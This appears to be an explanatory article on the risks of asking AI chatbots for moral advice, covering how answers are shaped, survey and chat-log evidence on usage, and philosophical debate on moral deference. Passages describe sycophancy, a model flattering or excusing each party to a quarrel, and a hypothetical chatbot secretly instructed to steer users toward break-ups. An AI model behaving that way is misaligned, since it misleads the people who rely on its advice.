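# Risks of relying on AI chatbots for moral advice when their answers can be steered

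## What it means to ask a chatbot for moral advice

People ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini moral questions, including whether an act was wrong, who is to blame for a quarrel, and what they ought to do about it. An answer to such a question is moral advice, as distinct from the facts, practical tips and words of comfort that often appear in the same reply. People have long taken these questions to friends, clergy and newspaper columnists. With chatbots, a few companies supply the advice to very large numbers of people, and the advice can change for reasons unrelated to the case, such as the wording of the question or an instruction that the asker never sees. People disagree about whether this makes chatbots dangerous as moral advisers, and part of the disagreement is about how a chatbot produces an answer.

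### From the question to the answer

Suppose a woman named Dana sees her best friend's husband kissing someone else in a restaurant. That night she asks a chatbot, "My best friend's husband is having an affair. Should I tell her?" A few seconds later it replies with four paragraphs recommending that she tell her friend, gently and soon.

The program behind the reply is a large language model (LLM), which engineers train on text until it produces likely and approved continuations of whatever text it receives. "Likely" comes from pre-training. The engineers cut an enormous body of writing into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. As *Technological folie à deux* (2025), a paper on chatbots and mental illness, explains, the procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its error. The measure of error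 is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

$$-\log p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far})$$

In training, a language model's loss is about 0.69 when it gives the correct next token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 when it gives that token a probability of 0.01. The loss formula doesn't measure whether the text is morally right. The model learns moral opinions because they help it predict what people write.

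The "approved" part comes from further training. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which a second model learns from human feedback which replies people prefer, and engineers use its scores as the reward when they adjust the chatbot. Companies now often add training text that they generate from a written statement of how the model should behave. So before Dana typed anything, raters' preferences and a document written by company staff had already influenced the answer she would get.

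Her two sentences are also only a small part of what the model receives. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's guide to how its models should behave, describes the input as a list of messages, each labelled with its source. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the app, user messages from the person typing, and tool messages from programs such as a web search. When instructions conflict, OpenAI's outrank the developer's and the developer's outrank the user's. Text from a web page has no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gives it some. The instructions that the company deploying a chatbot places before the conversation are commonly called the system prompt. If Dana has opened a marriage-counselling app rather than ChatGPT, its makers may have written a page on tone, topics to avoid and what to say about divorce. OpenAI notes that users may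 not know such messages exist, and that the developer may want something different from what the user wants.

Some companies publish part of this text. Anthropic releases the core system prompt of its chatbot, Claude. But Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, complained in September 2026 that the published version leaves out the blocks that Anthropic adds for memory, web search and other features. (Willison's source for the list was Claude's own description of its input, so the details may be off.)

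A chatbot's memory of a user can also affect its advice. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the feature can draw on past chats, saved notes, the user's standing instructions, files, and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI's 2026 announcement *Dreaming* describes a background process that compiles a picture of the user from many conversations without being asked to remember anything. In one of the announcement's examples, a traveller with a few free days in Singapore is offered the usual sights when memory is off, but a trip built around wildlife photography and air conditioning when it is on. Few people would mind this in an itinerary, but memory could also affect moral advice. Suppose Dana told the chatbot last spring about her own divorce and how she wished someone had warned her. That conversation could tip tonight's answer, and she might not find out. OpenAI warns that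 the memory summary may omit details and that the sources listed under a reply may not include every factor that shaped it.

If the chatbot looks things up, passages from what it finds also go into the input. *Retrieval-augmented reasoning with lean language models* (2025), for example, describes a system that puts the retrieved passages into the system prompt, along with details about the user, so that the passages can change from turn to turn without piling up in the conversation. A divorce lawyer's page on infidelity and a pastor's would give the model different material to work from. Dana may get a link to the page, but she usually won't see the passage as the model received it.

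Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which OpenAI doesn't show users except perhaps in summary. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the software cuts it, keeping the newest and most relevant parts. If Dana mentioned weeks ago, earlier in the same conversation, that her friend would rather not know about such things, the software may have cut that remark, and she may have no way to tell.

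At each step of writing an answer, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the software usually picks one at random in proportion to them. If the advice depends on whether the next token is "tell" or "wait", and these have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 (invented numbers), about three in ten people with exactly the same input will be advised to wait. A single changed answer therefore proves little about what caused the change, and a careful test has to ask each version of a question many times.

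Dana can see her question, the chatbot's reply, and perhaps a few links and a note about memory, but not the chatbot's training, the system prompt, the retrieved passages or most of the reasoning.

### Facts, considerations and verdicts

Dana could have asked for facts ("Do most people in my friend's position find out anyway?") or for considerations ("What should I think about before I decide?"). "Should I tell her?" is a request for a verdict, and so is "Would I be a bad friend if I kept quiet?"

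Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, use much the same division to sort real prompts by the role the user gives the chatbot. An Evaluator passes judgment ("Was my manager unfair to criticize me?"), whereas a Deliberator explains the relevant considerations and leaves the question open. A Decision-maker picks a course of action, whereas a Strategist lays out options. The paper calls the roles that give an answer "oracle" roles. These categories extend well beyond morality. A request to plan someone's evening or choose their fitness goals also counts as asking for a decision, so a count of oracle prompts includes some that are not moral questions.

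Offering considerations and giving a verdict are also less distinct than any typology suggests. A chatbot that lists five good reasons to tell the friend and one weak reason to keep quiet has effectively advised telling the friend.

Whatever Dana asked for, she can treat the answer as advice or defer to it. If the reply points out that her friend is about to buy a house with the husband, and Dana realises that this is why silence would be wrong, she has taken advice and now holds her view for a reason she can see. If she instead becomes convinced she must speak simply because the chatbot said so, she has shown moral deference, which means adopting a moral judgment because an adviser gave it, without seeing for oneself why it is right. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, the philosopher Robert Howell (2012) says that the test is what sustains a belief, rather than what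 first prompted it. The title refers to an imaginary phone app that answers moral questions on demand, which Howell invented ten years before ChatGPT.

In *Moral Testimony*, Alison Hills (2013) gives a parallel example of someone who wonders whether it is permissible to eat meat. No one disputes that she may trust a friend on whether animals can suffer. She may also take the friend's moral advice if she assesses it critically. The puzzle is whether she may believe that eating animals is wrong just because the friend says so, when the friend gives no reasons.

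Deference comes in degrees. Dana might follow the recommendation without deciding whether it is correct, which Howell calls active deference. In doxastic deference, she also comes to believe that it is correct. A survey of people's moral opinions would miss active deference. Dana might also already believe in both honesty and staying out of other people's marriages, and want help only in weighing them. Howell compares this to using a priest as a "moral calculator" and calls it derivative deference, because the verdict still rests on the asker's own values. In foundational deference, she adopts a value she did not hold before. With a chatbot, it is hard to know which of these is happening, because Dana cannot see whose weighting of the values produced the answer.

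Moral outsourcing is the habit of handing moral questions to an adviser instead of deliberating about them oneself. A single consultation matters little. Sharma and colleagues look for something close to this habit by searching chat records for users who delegate moral and value judgments to the AI. They ask whether deference leaves people with judgments that are not authentically their own, but do not regard it as bad in itself, since children defer to their parents. Philosophers disagree about whether moral deference is objectionable even when the adviser is right.

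### Manipulable and manipulative advisers

An adviser is manipulable if something other than the moral facts of the case can change its verdict. If Dana adds that she once promised her friend to keep such news to herself, perhaps the advice should change, since a promise bears on what is right. There is also some justification for a different answer if she writes that she saw a kiss rather than an affair. But if the chatbot answers yes to both "Should I tell her?" and "Should I stay out of it?", the change in its advice is unjustified, because only the wording of the question is different.

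That last case is an example of framing sensitivity, in which the verdict changes when only the wording or presentation of the case differs. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or excuse the person it is talking to. A sycophantic model might tell Dana's friend and the unfaithful husband each that the other is mostly at fault. Upstream steering changes the advice through training, system prompts, stored memory or documents the model takes in.

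Researchers can test for all this without agreeing on the right answer, which is useful because chatbots often face moral questions that have no single agreed answer, as OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). If a chatbot says "tell her" and "don't tell her" about the same case, the two verdicts cannot both be right, whichever moral theory is true. Researchers can therefore compare a model's answers with one another and report a flip rate, the share of cases in which the verdict changes after an alteration that should not matter. The method's weakness is that deciding which alterations should not matter is itself a moral judgment, and sometimes a debatable one.

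A manipulative adviser, by contrast, influences the asker by means that are hidden or that bypass reason. Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most proposals into three rough groups, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Each fits some cases poorly. For instance, the idea that manipulation is hidden influence fits gaslighting well but nagging poorly, because people notice when they are being nagged.

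On the pressure account, a chatbot that told Dana she would be a coward to keep quiet might be manipulative even if no rewording changed its verdict. A chatbot whose advice changes with the phrasing is manipulable, but it may give open and sensible reasons each time, in which case nobody has manipulated Dana. Both problems can also occur together. If the owner of a dating service secretly instructs its chatbot to favour break-ups, the owner is influencing Dana by hidden means, even if every reason she receives is sound as far as it goes.

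### Two kinds of moral judgment, and two trolleys

A utilitarian judgment is based on consequences, so the right act is the one that leaves people best off overall. A deontological judgment is based on duties and rights, which can forbid an act even when it would do more good. On Dana's question, a utilitarian would ask whether everyone concerned would be better off if the friend knew, while a deontologist would ask whether Dana owes her friend the truth or owes someone her silence. Quite often they would recommend the same thing.

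Researchers use the trolley dilemmas when they want cases where utilitarian and deontological ethics can lead to different judgments. The dilemmas go back to papers by Philippa Foot in 1967 and Judith Jarvis Thomson in 1976. *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) uses the two standard versions. In the "switch" dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the "bridge" dilemma, someone can stop the trolley by pushing a large stranger off a bridge onto the track. Utilitarians tend to accept the sacrifice in both. Under Kantian ethics, the best-known deontological theory, the push is wrong because it uses a fellow human as a means, but the judgment on the switch is less clear. Most people favour hitting the switch and oppose pushing the stranger.

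The dilemmas suit experiments on advice because each calls for a yes or no and researchers know the usual response in advance, so a shift is easy to see. They don't closely resemble the problem Dana brought to the chatbot, because she has a history with the people involved and has to guess at the outcomes.

Krügel and colleagues also give an early example of inconsistent moral advice from a chatbot. In the weeks after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, they repeatedly asked it, in different wordings, whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. Because they both reworded and repeated the question, the example does not show whether the answers changed because of the wording or by chance. The model is also long out of date.

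### The argument in six premises

The claim that all this is a danger to society, and more than a hazard for Dana, rests on six premises.

1. Many people ask chatbots for moral advice.
2. Many of them adopt the answer in place of their own judgment.
3. Wording, flattery or a third party can steer the answer without the asker seeing it.
4. Steered answers change people's moral judgments.
5. The changes add up, because many people share a few advisers.
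6. The checks that restrained earlier moral advisers are weak here.

The fifth premise concerns correlated influence, in which one shared adviser pushes many people the same way. Cheng and colleagues warn that if many people defer to the same few systems on similar personal questions, the companies behind those systems gain disproportionate influence over people's values. On the lack of checks on this influence, *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) argues that people can't meaningfully hold a chatbot responsible for its advice the way they can a clinician or a caregiver. That claim doesn't cover the company that runs the chatbot, so the argument also needs the checks on companies to be weak.

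Each premise could be false even if the others are true. Many people might ask chatbots for moral advice and then do what they already intended to do. A chatbot might give consistent answers when a question is reworded but still be steered by a system prompt. A steered answer might change someone's opinion during an experiment but have no effect a month later. Courts, journalists or rival chatbots might fill the role that bishops and newspaper editors once did.

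The premise that individual effects add up is the easiest to take for granted. If chance or stray wording changes the advice, some people in Dana's position will be pushed toward telling and others toward silence. Across a population these pushes may cancel out, even if they serve each person badly. Sycophancy could harden both sides of a quarrel without changing the average view of who was right. It could also push everyone the same way, if chatbots excuse nearly everybody and apologies become rarer. Training and widely used system prompts are more plausible sources of correlated influence, since they are the same across many conversations. Even if the pushes do cancel out, the other premises still describe a real harm, in which chatbots give many people unreliable advice one at a time, as careless friends do.

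## How many people ask chatbots for moral advice

Few surveys directly measure how many people ask chatbots for moral advice. Most cover "advice" or "emotional support", and someone who has asked a chatbot whether to report a cheating colleague could honestly answer yes or no to a question about either. The results therefore depend a good deal on how each question is worded.

### Surveys of advice and emotional support

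*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of US adults use chatbots and about a quarter use them daily. The Pew Research Center surveyed a nationally representative sample of 5,119 adults from 17 to 23 February 2026. In August 2024, 33% said they had ever used a chatbot, though Pew worded that question differently.

Pew then asked the 2,605 users whether they ever use chatbots for each of several purposes. According to the full results from Pew Research Center (2026), one item read "For emotional support or advice", and 20% of users said yes, which comes to 10% of all adults. The item is a poor match for moral advice. Someone who wants comfort after a breakup counts. Someone who asks whether it would be wrong to skip a cousin's wedding may not count, if they take "emotional" to describe the advice as well as the support. (Pew's own report refers to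 "emotional advice", so its writers seem to read the item that way.)

For comparison, 42% of chatbot users ask for medical advice and 40% ask for diet and fitness information. Each group makes up 20% of all adults. Only 8% of users, or 4% of adults, use chatbots for companionship.

Younger adults use chatbots much more than older ones. Gottfried and colleagues report that 57% of adults under 50 use ChatGPT, compared with 28% of those aged 50 and older. These figures cover any use, so they don't show whether younger users are also more likely to ask for advice.

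### A direct question about moral advice

For *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (2026), Zheng, Law and colleagues asked participants directly, "How often do you seek moral advice from an AI chatbot?" Participants answered on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more). The researchers recruited 348 Americans in March 2025 and another 347 that September through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. They balanced both samples by sex, age, ethnicity and politics.

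The paper examines which people ask chatbots for moral advice more often than others, but its main text gives neither the average answer nor the share of people who answered "never". The data are public, so other researchers could calculate both, but people who take online surveys for money may well use chatbots more than the general population does.

Zheng and colleagues found that more religious participants tended to ask chatbots for moral advice more. They scored religious behaviour by averaging how often each participant prayed and attended services. Its correlation with asking chatbots for moral advice was 0.31 in the first sample and 0.33 in the second, so religious behaviour accounts for about a tenth of the variation in asking. After the researchers adjusted for age, education, income, social status and politics, each extra point of religious behaviour was associated with a 0.30-point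 higher score for asking in both samples. That amounts to a difference of nearly two points on the seven-point scale between the least and most observant people.

To look for reasons, the researchers used mediation analysis, which splits an association into parts that run through other measured traits. For each trait $i$, they multiplied the slope from religious behaviour to the trait ($a_i$) by the slope from the trait to asking chatbots ($b_i$). Whatever association remains is the direct part, $c'$:

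$$\text{total} = c' + \sum_i a_i b_i$$

The most important trait was how often people sought moral advice from 13 other sources, none of them AI or explicitly religious. In the first sample, each point of religious behaviour was associated with 0.256 points more of this general advice-seeking, and each point of general advice-seeking was associated with 0.882 points more use of chatbots for moral advice. Multiplying the two gives 0.226, or about 70% of the total of 0.316. The belief that chatbots are trusted authorities on moral questions accounted for another 0.067. In the second sample, general advice-seeking accounted for 0.162 and the belief for 0.081, out of a total of 0.357.

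Open-mindedness about moral issues, deference to authority and a tendency to see chatbots as humanlike didn't reliably help to explain the link once the model included those two traits. Believing that morality is objective didn't help even when the researchers tested it alone.

So religious people seem to ask chatbots more often largely because they ask everyone more often. If so, there is somewhat less reason for alarm about this group, since a person who consults a sister, a doctor and a chatbot has some protection against bad advice from any one of them. The second study adds a little support, because it found a stronger link between religious behaviour and asking chatbots among people with better access to other sources of advice. But this result didn't hold up when the study used participants' own ratings of how religious they were.

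These findings are correlational, because participants answered every question at one time and were not assigned to be more or less religious. A scrupulous temperament might lead someone both to pray more and to seek more advice, even if prayer itself doesn't lead people to seek advice. The mediation analysis can't rule this out, because it assumes the direction of each effect. People who tend to pick high numbers would also produce some of the correlation, because participants rated prayer, asking other people and asking chatbots on the same scale, from "never" to "once a day or more".

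### What the companies' records contain

Chat records show what people ask chatbots without relying on what they remember or admit. But someone still has to decide what counts as moral advice, and the companies that hold most of the records have generally counted other categories of conversation.

OpenAI studied consumer ChatGPT accounts in 2025 with a Harvard economist. Fortune (2025) reported that more than 70% of messages were unrelated to work, up from 53% in June 2024. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary on DeepLearning.AI's website, puts "practical guidance" at 28.3% of use, writing at 28.1% and information-seeking at 21.3%. None of these categories isolates moral questions, and practical guidance presumably also includes requests such as how to fix a dripping tap.

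Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) comes closer. The company drew a random sample of a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered it for unique users, which left about 639,000. An automatic classifier then picked out 37,657 of these, or about 6%, in which people asked what they specifically should do in their personal lives. This definition fits Dana's "Should I tell her?" well. It excludes requests for general opinions, so asking whether it is wrong to eat meat probably wouldn't count. It may also miss questions of blame such as "Was I unfair to my sister?", which aren't about what to do next.

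Anthropic sorted the 37,657 conversations into nine domains, one of which was ethics. The post gives percentages only for the four largest, which were health and wellness (27%), career (26%), relationships (12%) and personal finance (11%). Ethics was therefore the main topic of fewer than 11% of these conversations, or less than 0.65% of all conversations in the sample. Adding every relationship conversation, the category Dana's would have fallen into, raises the upper limit to about 1.4%. That total includes many relationship questions that aren't moral and leaves out some career and parenting questions that are, so about 1% seems a fair guess for the share of Claude conversations that seek personal moral advice.

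One percent of conversations can still involve a large share of users. If each conversation has the same probability $p$ of containing a request for moral advice, then someone who has $n$ conversations in a year asks at least once with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, this is 63%. The true share is probably a good deal lower, because some people ask often and others use chatbots only to write code. But a small percentage of traffic is very weak evidence of how many people ask.

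About 22% of people who sought guidance from Claude mentioned that they had also turned to friends, family, professionals or digital sources, and others may have done so without mentioning it. Claude's users are an unusual group. In Pew's survey, 6% of US adults used Claude, compared with 44% who used ChatGPT.

A more basic problem is that outsiders can't check company reports. Guo, in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, quotes the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel: "There is no independent source to corroborate it." The companies also choose the categories. An earlier Anthropic study, for instance, grouped interpersonal advice with counselling, companionship and sexual roleplay, which makes sense for a study of emotional use but doesn't help anyone count moral questions.

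In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside research groups each study roughly 250,000 conversations, but none of them studied moral advice. The groups wrote questions, Claude answered them for each conversation, and the researchers saw only the resulting categories and percentages. Anthropic acknowledges that a badly worded question can produce misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. The same risk applies to Anthropic's own figure of 6%, although its staff can revise their questions over several weeks and did check a small number of classifications by hand.

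### Verdicts and considerations in chat records

Cheng and colleagues offer the most detailed evidence on what people want when they ask chatbots personal questions. Their typology covers requests for a chatbot to act as a judge or decision-maker, interpret people, or write personal messages. They pair each of these "oracle" roles with an alternative that leaves more of the thinking to the user. They used a language model to classify prompts from two public collections, WildChat (ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024) and ThoughtTrace (conversations from 1,058 people in 2026).

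| Task | Oracle role | Alternative role | Oracle share in WildChat and ThoughtTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter | Contextualizer | over 90% in both |
| Judging | Evaluator | Deliberator | over 90% in both |
| Choosing an action | Decision-maker | Strategist | 44% and 45% |
| Expressing oneself | Ghost-writer | Editor | 56% and 52% |

When people ask what to believe about themselves or someone else, they nearly always want an interpretation or a verdict rather than just a list of considerations. When they are choosing what to do, they ask for options slightly more often than for a decision.

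The percentages cover only prompts that count as personal questions. Those made up 38% of ThoughtTrace and 18% of the WildChat prompts left after the researchers filtered out purely factual and creative ones. Cheng and colleagues give no separate share for moral questions. Evaluator is the nearest role, but it also includes predictions, such as whether a relationship will improve.

The classifier seems accurate enough for this purpose, since two human annotators each agreed with 27 of the 30 Evaluator labels they checked. They agreed with only 9 and 14 of the 30 Interpreter labels, so the figures for interpretation are less reliable. Also, someone who asks a blunt question may not want a blunt answer. They may type "Was I unreasonable?" because it is quicker than asking for several perspectives, and still treat the reply as one opinion among several.

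The researchers also asked people to donate their chat histories, because public collections can't show how the same people change over several years. Of 932 people who began the survey on Prolific, 139 qualified because they regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters and had had more than 50 conversations. Of those, 52 completed the study. They supplied 140,834 messages from December 2022 to August 2026, of which 30,645 were personal questions.

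For a given person, the odds that a personal question took an oracle form rose by a factor of 1.40 a year (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 1.63). Someone who started at 50% would be at about 58% a year later. The odds that a message about relationships was an Evaluator request, the role closest to moral judgment, rose faster, doubling each year over the last two years of data.

As a share of all messages, though, oracle requests stayed roughly flat, partly because people asked chatbots to write personal messages for them much less often. But total use doubled every year, so the average donor sent 2.27 times as many oracle requests each year as the year before.

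WildChat doesn't show the same trend. The overall share of oracle requests did not change significantly, whether the researchers counted all prompts or only personal questions. Evaluator requests rose as a share of personal questions, but the evidence weakened when the researchers gave each user equal weight (p = 0.08). These results may be compatible, since individuals could ask for more verdicts the longer they use chatbots while new users keep the average steady. WildChat also covers only about a year, and an early one. Still, the evidence for growth comes mostly from 52 heavy users who were willing to share their chat histories, so it can't be assumed to hold for all users.

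The donors were poor judges of their own habits. Before seeing any analysis, they ranked the roles in which they used chatbots. They left out an oracle role that was actually in their top three, or ranked it near the bottom, 49% of the time, compared with 19% for the other roles. As a group, they ranked Deliberator second, but it was second to last in their messages. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent role. Some of the gap may come from differences between how donors interpreted the roles and how the classifier applied them, but 92% of donors agreed afterwards that the analysis accurately reflected their use. When asked how their use compared with what they wanted, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, and 25 said they used it about the right amount.

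Self-reports like those in the Pew and Zheng surveys may understate how often people seek moral advice if people think they ask for help with deliberating when they actually ask for verdicts.

A chatbot's behaviour may also affect how often people ask it for verdicts. Cheng and colleagues classified 95,405 messages from a three-week trial that randomly assigned 1,015 Americans to talk to a sycophantic, a challenging or a balanced chatbot. Requests for verdicts ("oracle requests") made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one. The differences are small and did not grow over the three weeks. Flattery can't be the whole explanation, because the challenging chatbot received a similar share of requests to the sycophantic one.

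In another experiment, 520 people discussed a real decision in their lives with a language model that the researchers labelled either "AI" or "human". Oracle requests made up 20.0% of messages to the "AI" and 11.1% of messages to the "human". The researchers had told the "human" model to act like a person, so its replies may explain some of the difference, but the result fits the idea that people ask a machine for a verdict more readily than they ask a stranger.

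### A rough range

A reasonable guess is that 5% to 20% of US adults, or roughly 13 to 54 million people, sometimes ask chatbots for moral advice. The lower end assumes that half of those who told Pew they use chatbots for emotional support or advice have also asked what they ought to do or who was to blame. The upper end assumes that moral questions are no more common than medical ones, which 20% of adults ask. On Claude, at least, health is a much larger topic than relationships or ethics. If people under-report this use as badly as the 52 donors did, the true share could be higher, though it could not exceed the 49% of adults Pew found using chatbots in February 2026.

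A very large number of people worldwide could be asking chatbots for moral advice, even if only a small share of users do. Zheng and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in early 2026. If one in a hundred of them asks a moral question in a given week, nine million people do so. The argument needs only a large number of people, so its first premise is probably true, even though moral advice is a small part of what chatbots do.

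It is still unclear how often a typical person who asks chatbots for moral advice does so, or how many of these people ask nobody else. Putting Zheng and colleagues' question to a sample like Pew's would be a fairly cheap way to establish how many people seek such advice. Finding out how serious their questions are would be harder, because in a simple count, whether to tip a rude waiter counts as much as whether to take a parent off life support.

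## When it is reasonable to defer to a moral adviser

The argument's second premise is that many people adopt a chatbot's moral advice in place of their own judgment. How much this matters depends partly on whether it is a fault to defer to others on moral questions. Most people would think it sensible for Dana to take a drug on her doctor's recommendation without knowing how it works. But many would find it odd if she gave up meat only because a friend told her that eating it is wrong, and she could offer no reason of her own. Philosophers call this difference the asymmetry of deference, and since the late 1990s they have argued about whether it is real and what explains it.

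Relying on a friend only for the facts behind a moral judgment is uncontroversial. Howell calls this empirical moral deference and sees little wrong with it. The dispute is about cases where the adviser supplies the moral judgment itself.

### Knowledge without understanding

Hills accepts that people can gain moral knowledge by trusting a reliable adviser, but she objects that they don't gain moral understanding that way.

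1. Understanding why an act is wrong is a set of abilities. They include following an explanation, giving one in your own words, and reaching the right conclusion in similar cases.
2. People develop these abilities through practice, and a bare verdict doesn't supply them.
3. An act has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right, which takes understanding.
4. A virtuous person typically acts from understanding, so someone who relies on bare verdicts falls short of a moral ideal.

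Suppose the chatbot tells Dana to speak up, and she does so without understanding why. A month later she learns that a colleague's business partner is stealing from him. She has to ask the chatbot again, because she knows only what it told her to do the first time. If she had understood that silence was wrong because her friend was about to buy a house with the husband, she could ask herself whether the colleague also stands to lose something by not knowing.

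Kant's example of two shopkeepers illustrates the third premise. Both give customers the right change, but one does so out of duty and the other because honesty is good for business. Only the first acts with moral worth. Hills adds someone who gives the right change only because another person said it was right. His motives may be good, but he hasn't chosen the act for the reasons that make it right.

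Howell disputes that last step. If Sally learns from her priest that lying is wrong, she can then tell the truth because lying is wrong, and the priest is merely how she found out. The second premise is also hard to apply to chatbots, because Hills is mainly concerned with advice that comes without reasons, and Dana's chatbot gave her four paragraphs of them. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that testimony can produce moral understanding when it is cooperative rather than deferential, and a long exchange with a chatbot might sometimes qualify. But Dana's belief may not rest on the reasons she was given. If she would have been just as satisfied with four paragraphs in favour of silence, she is probably still deferring.

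Hills concludes that relying on *moral testimony*, or taking an adviser's word on a moral question, is usually less than ideal but not always unacceptable. She compares moral judgment to drinking. A temperate person stops after one glass of wine, but someone who knows they won't stop shouldn't try to imitate this. Likewise, some people should practise making moral judgments, while others would do better to find a good adviser and do as they are told. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), a blog post replying to Hills, plausibly argues that the drawbacks of moral testimony don't give anyone a reason to ignore reliable advice, since ignoring it wouldn't produce understanding either.

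### Google Morals

Howell tries to isolate what is wrong with moral deference by imagining Google Morals, an app that answers moral questions, and removing the ordinary reasons to distrust it. He assumes that there are objective moral truths and that the app can be known to be reliable. A user who wonders whether it is wrong to cause pain to animals that can't reason types the question and gets the answer "yes". Many people depend on Google Maps to get around a city, and nobody thinks less of them for it, so Howell asks why depending on Google Morals seems different. He still thinks something is wrong with relying on the app, so he looks for an explanation other than error.

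Howell first considers the risk of manipulation. Moral advisers may have motives to mislead, and it can be hard to tell which of them are competent. But suppose a future brain scanner could reveal what an expert sincerely believes. Nobody could then deceive the user, yet adopting the expert's belief would still seem wrong to Howell. He makes the same point with an example of amnesia. A man who has forgotten his wife's name should trust evidence of what he used to think it was. But if he has forgotten his moral views and discovers that he once thought abortion was wrong, it seems strange for him to start believing it again for that reason, although no one is trying to manipulate him.

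Next he uses four invented characters to test the idea that what's missing is understanding. Sam has written two excellent dissertations, one defending utilitarianism and one attacking it, and can't decide between them. He asks the app which theory is true, and when it answers "utilitarianism", he concludes that he should take a healthy man's organs to save five other people. Urkel knows moral theory thoroughly but has no moral intuitions, so he gets his basic judgments from the app and reasons from there. If the app is right, both men can explain their conclusions and apply them to new cases, which is what Hills requires for understanding, but both still seem to lack something.

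The other two characters lack understanding but seem better off in some respects. Alastair has strong intuitions and a careful theory, but a subtle mistake leads him to false conclusions, and he can't understand why a conclusion is true if it is false. Ursula is poor at explaining herself, but she reliably does the right thing and has appropriate feelings about it.

Howell thinks Sam and Urkel lack integration. On his broadly Aristotelian view, a virtue is a stable disposition in which someone's beliefs, feelings and motives support one another. A generous person believes in giving, wants to give, and doesn't resent it afterwards. Google Morals can supply the belief without the feelings and motives. Howell compares this to believing an expert who says Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera, but feeling nothing when you listen to it.

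Deferring to a moral adviser can go wrong in several ways. Needing to ask may reveal a defect the person already had, as when someone has to look up whether suffering is bad. The person may then act on the advice without drawing on the kindness or honesty they do have. The new belief may also stay disconnected from their other beliefs, so that they don't notice when it conflicts with those beliefs. Such a person can become unpredictable in whom they praise and blame, which makes them harder to trust.

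Howell's most sympathetic example of someone who defers is Gary, who has moral intuitions but distrusts them. Gary doubts that study would help, since he might end up like Alastair, so he consults the app on every moral question. Howell grants that Gary sincerely wants to do right and may succeed. He finds fault with Gary's character but leaves open the possibility that Gary should keep using the app.

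Hills doubts that deference is special in this respect. Someone can "just see" that stem cell research is acceptable without connecting it to anything else they believe, and trusting a good adviser could be the first step towards better-integrated views. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, rejects the explanations based on understanding, virtue, emotion and autonomy, but still defends moderate pessimism about moral testimony. Critics of deference therefore agree more on their conclusion than on the reasons for it.

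Even if Howell is right, deferring mostly harms the character of the person who defers. His argument alone can't show a danger to society, though people who stop practising moral judgment might lose some skill at it. Howell also assumes that the app is reliable, because he wanted to know what would be wrong with deferring to a perfect adviser. He could therefore set manipulation aside, but chatbots are not perfect.

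### Why deference is often sensible

Sliwa (2012) argues in *In defense of moral testimony* that the asymmetry is an illusion that comes from strange examples, and she offers ordinary ones instead. An engaged couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more for the wedding. A journalist going to a conflict zone doesn't know whether dodging her family's questions would be lying. A schoolgirl can't tell whether her friends are teasing a new classmate or bullying her. Each asks a friend with good judgment and accepts the answer, and none of them seems to have done anything wrong.

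One of the two reasons Sliwa gives why a friend might judge better than the person asking is that the person asking may be biased. The couple would save money if it were fair to ask for more, and the schoolgirl doesn't want to get her friends into trouble. You can know you are biased without knowing how far to correct for it, and thinking longer may only give you time to talk yourself out of an unwelcome answer. Dana may be in the same position if she has never liked the husband.

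The other reason to defer is skill. Some people notice rudeness in an email that others miss, just as an experienced doctor notices a shadow on an X-ray that a student takes for a smudge. Hills recounts the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but recognises only blatant cases. When the women he knows call someone sexist and he can't see why, Jones thinks he should take their word for it.

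Sliwa then explains away the cases that make deference look bad. In one, a man sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether saving the child is worth ruining his suit. It is disturbing that he doesn't know, but since he doesn't, phoning is the best thing he can do. In another, someone always asks her mother what to do so that she can blame her mother later. She is dodging responsibility, and a scientist who deferred to a lab partner for the same reason would be equally at fault.

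Deferring goes wrong in the meat-eating example for a different reason. Thoughtful, well-informed people disagree about whether eating meat is wrong, so a friend who is generally sensible may not be reliable on that question, and another sensible friend would have given the opposite answer. Sliwa compares this to owning a painting that some experts attribute to Monet and others call a fake, where you can't settle the matter by believing whichever expert you happened to ask.

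Her defence therefore supports asking a chatbot about wedding contributions and awkward emails, where a good adviser plausibly knows better, but not asking it whether abortion is wrong and adopting the reply.

David Enoch goes further in *Moral Deference*, arguing that people have a duty to minimise their risk of acting wrongly, other things being equal, and that this duty sometimes requires them to defer to a moral expert. If Dana would choose wrongly on 20% of questions like hers and an adviser on only 10% (invented numbers), refusing the advice would double her risk of acting wrongly.

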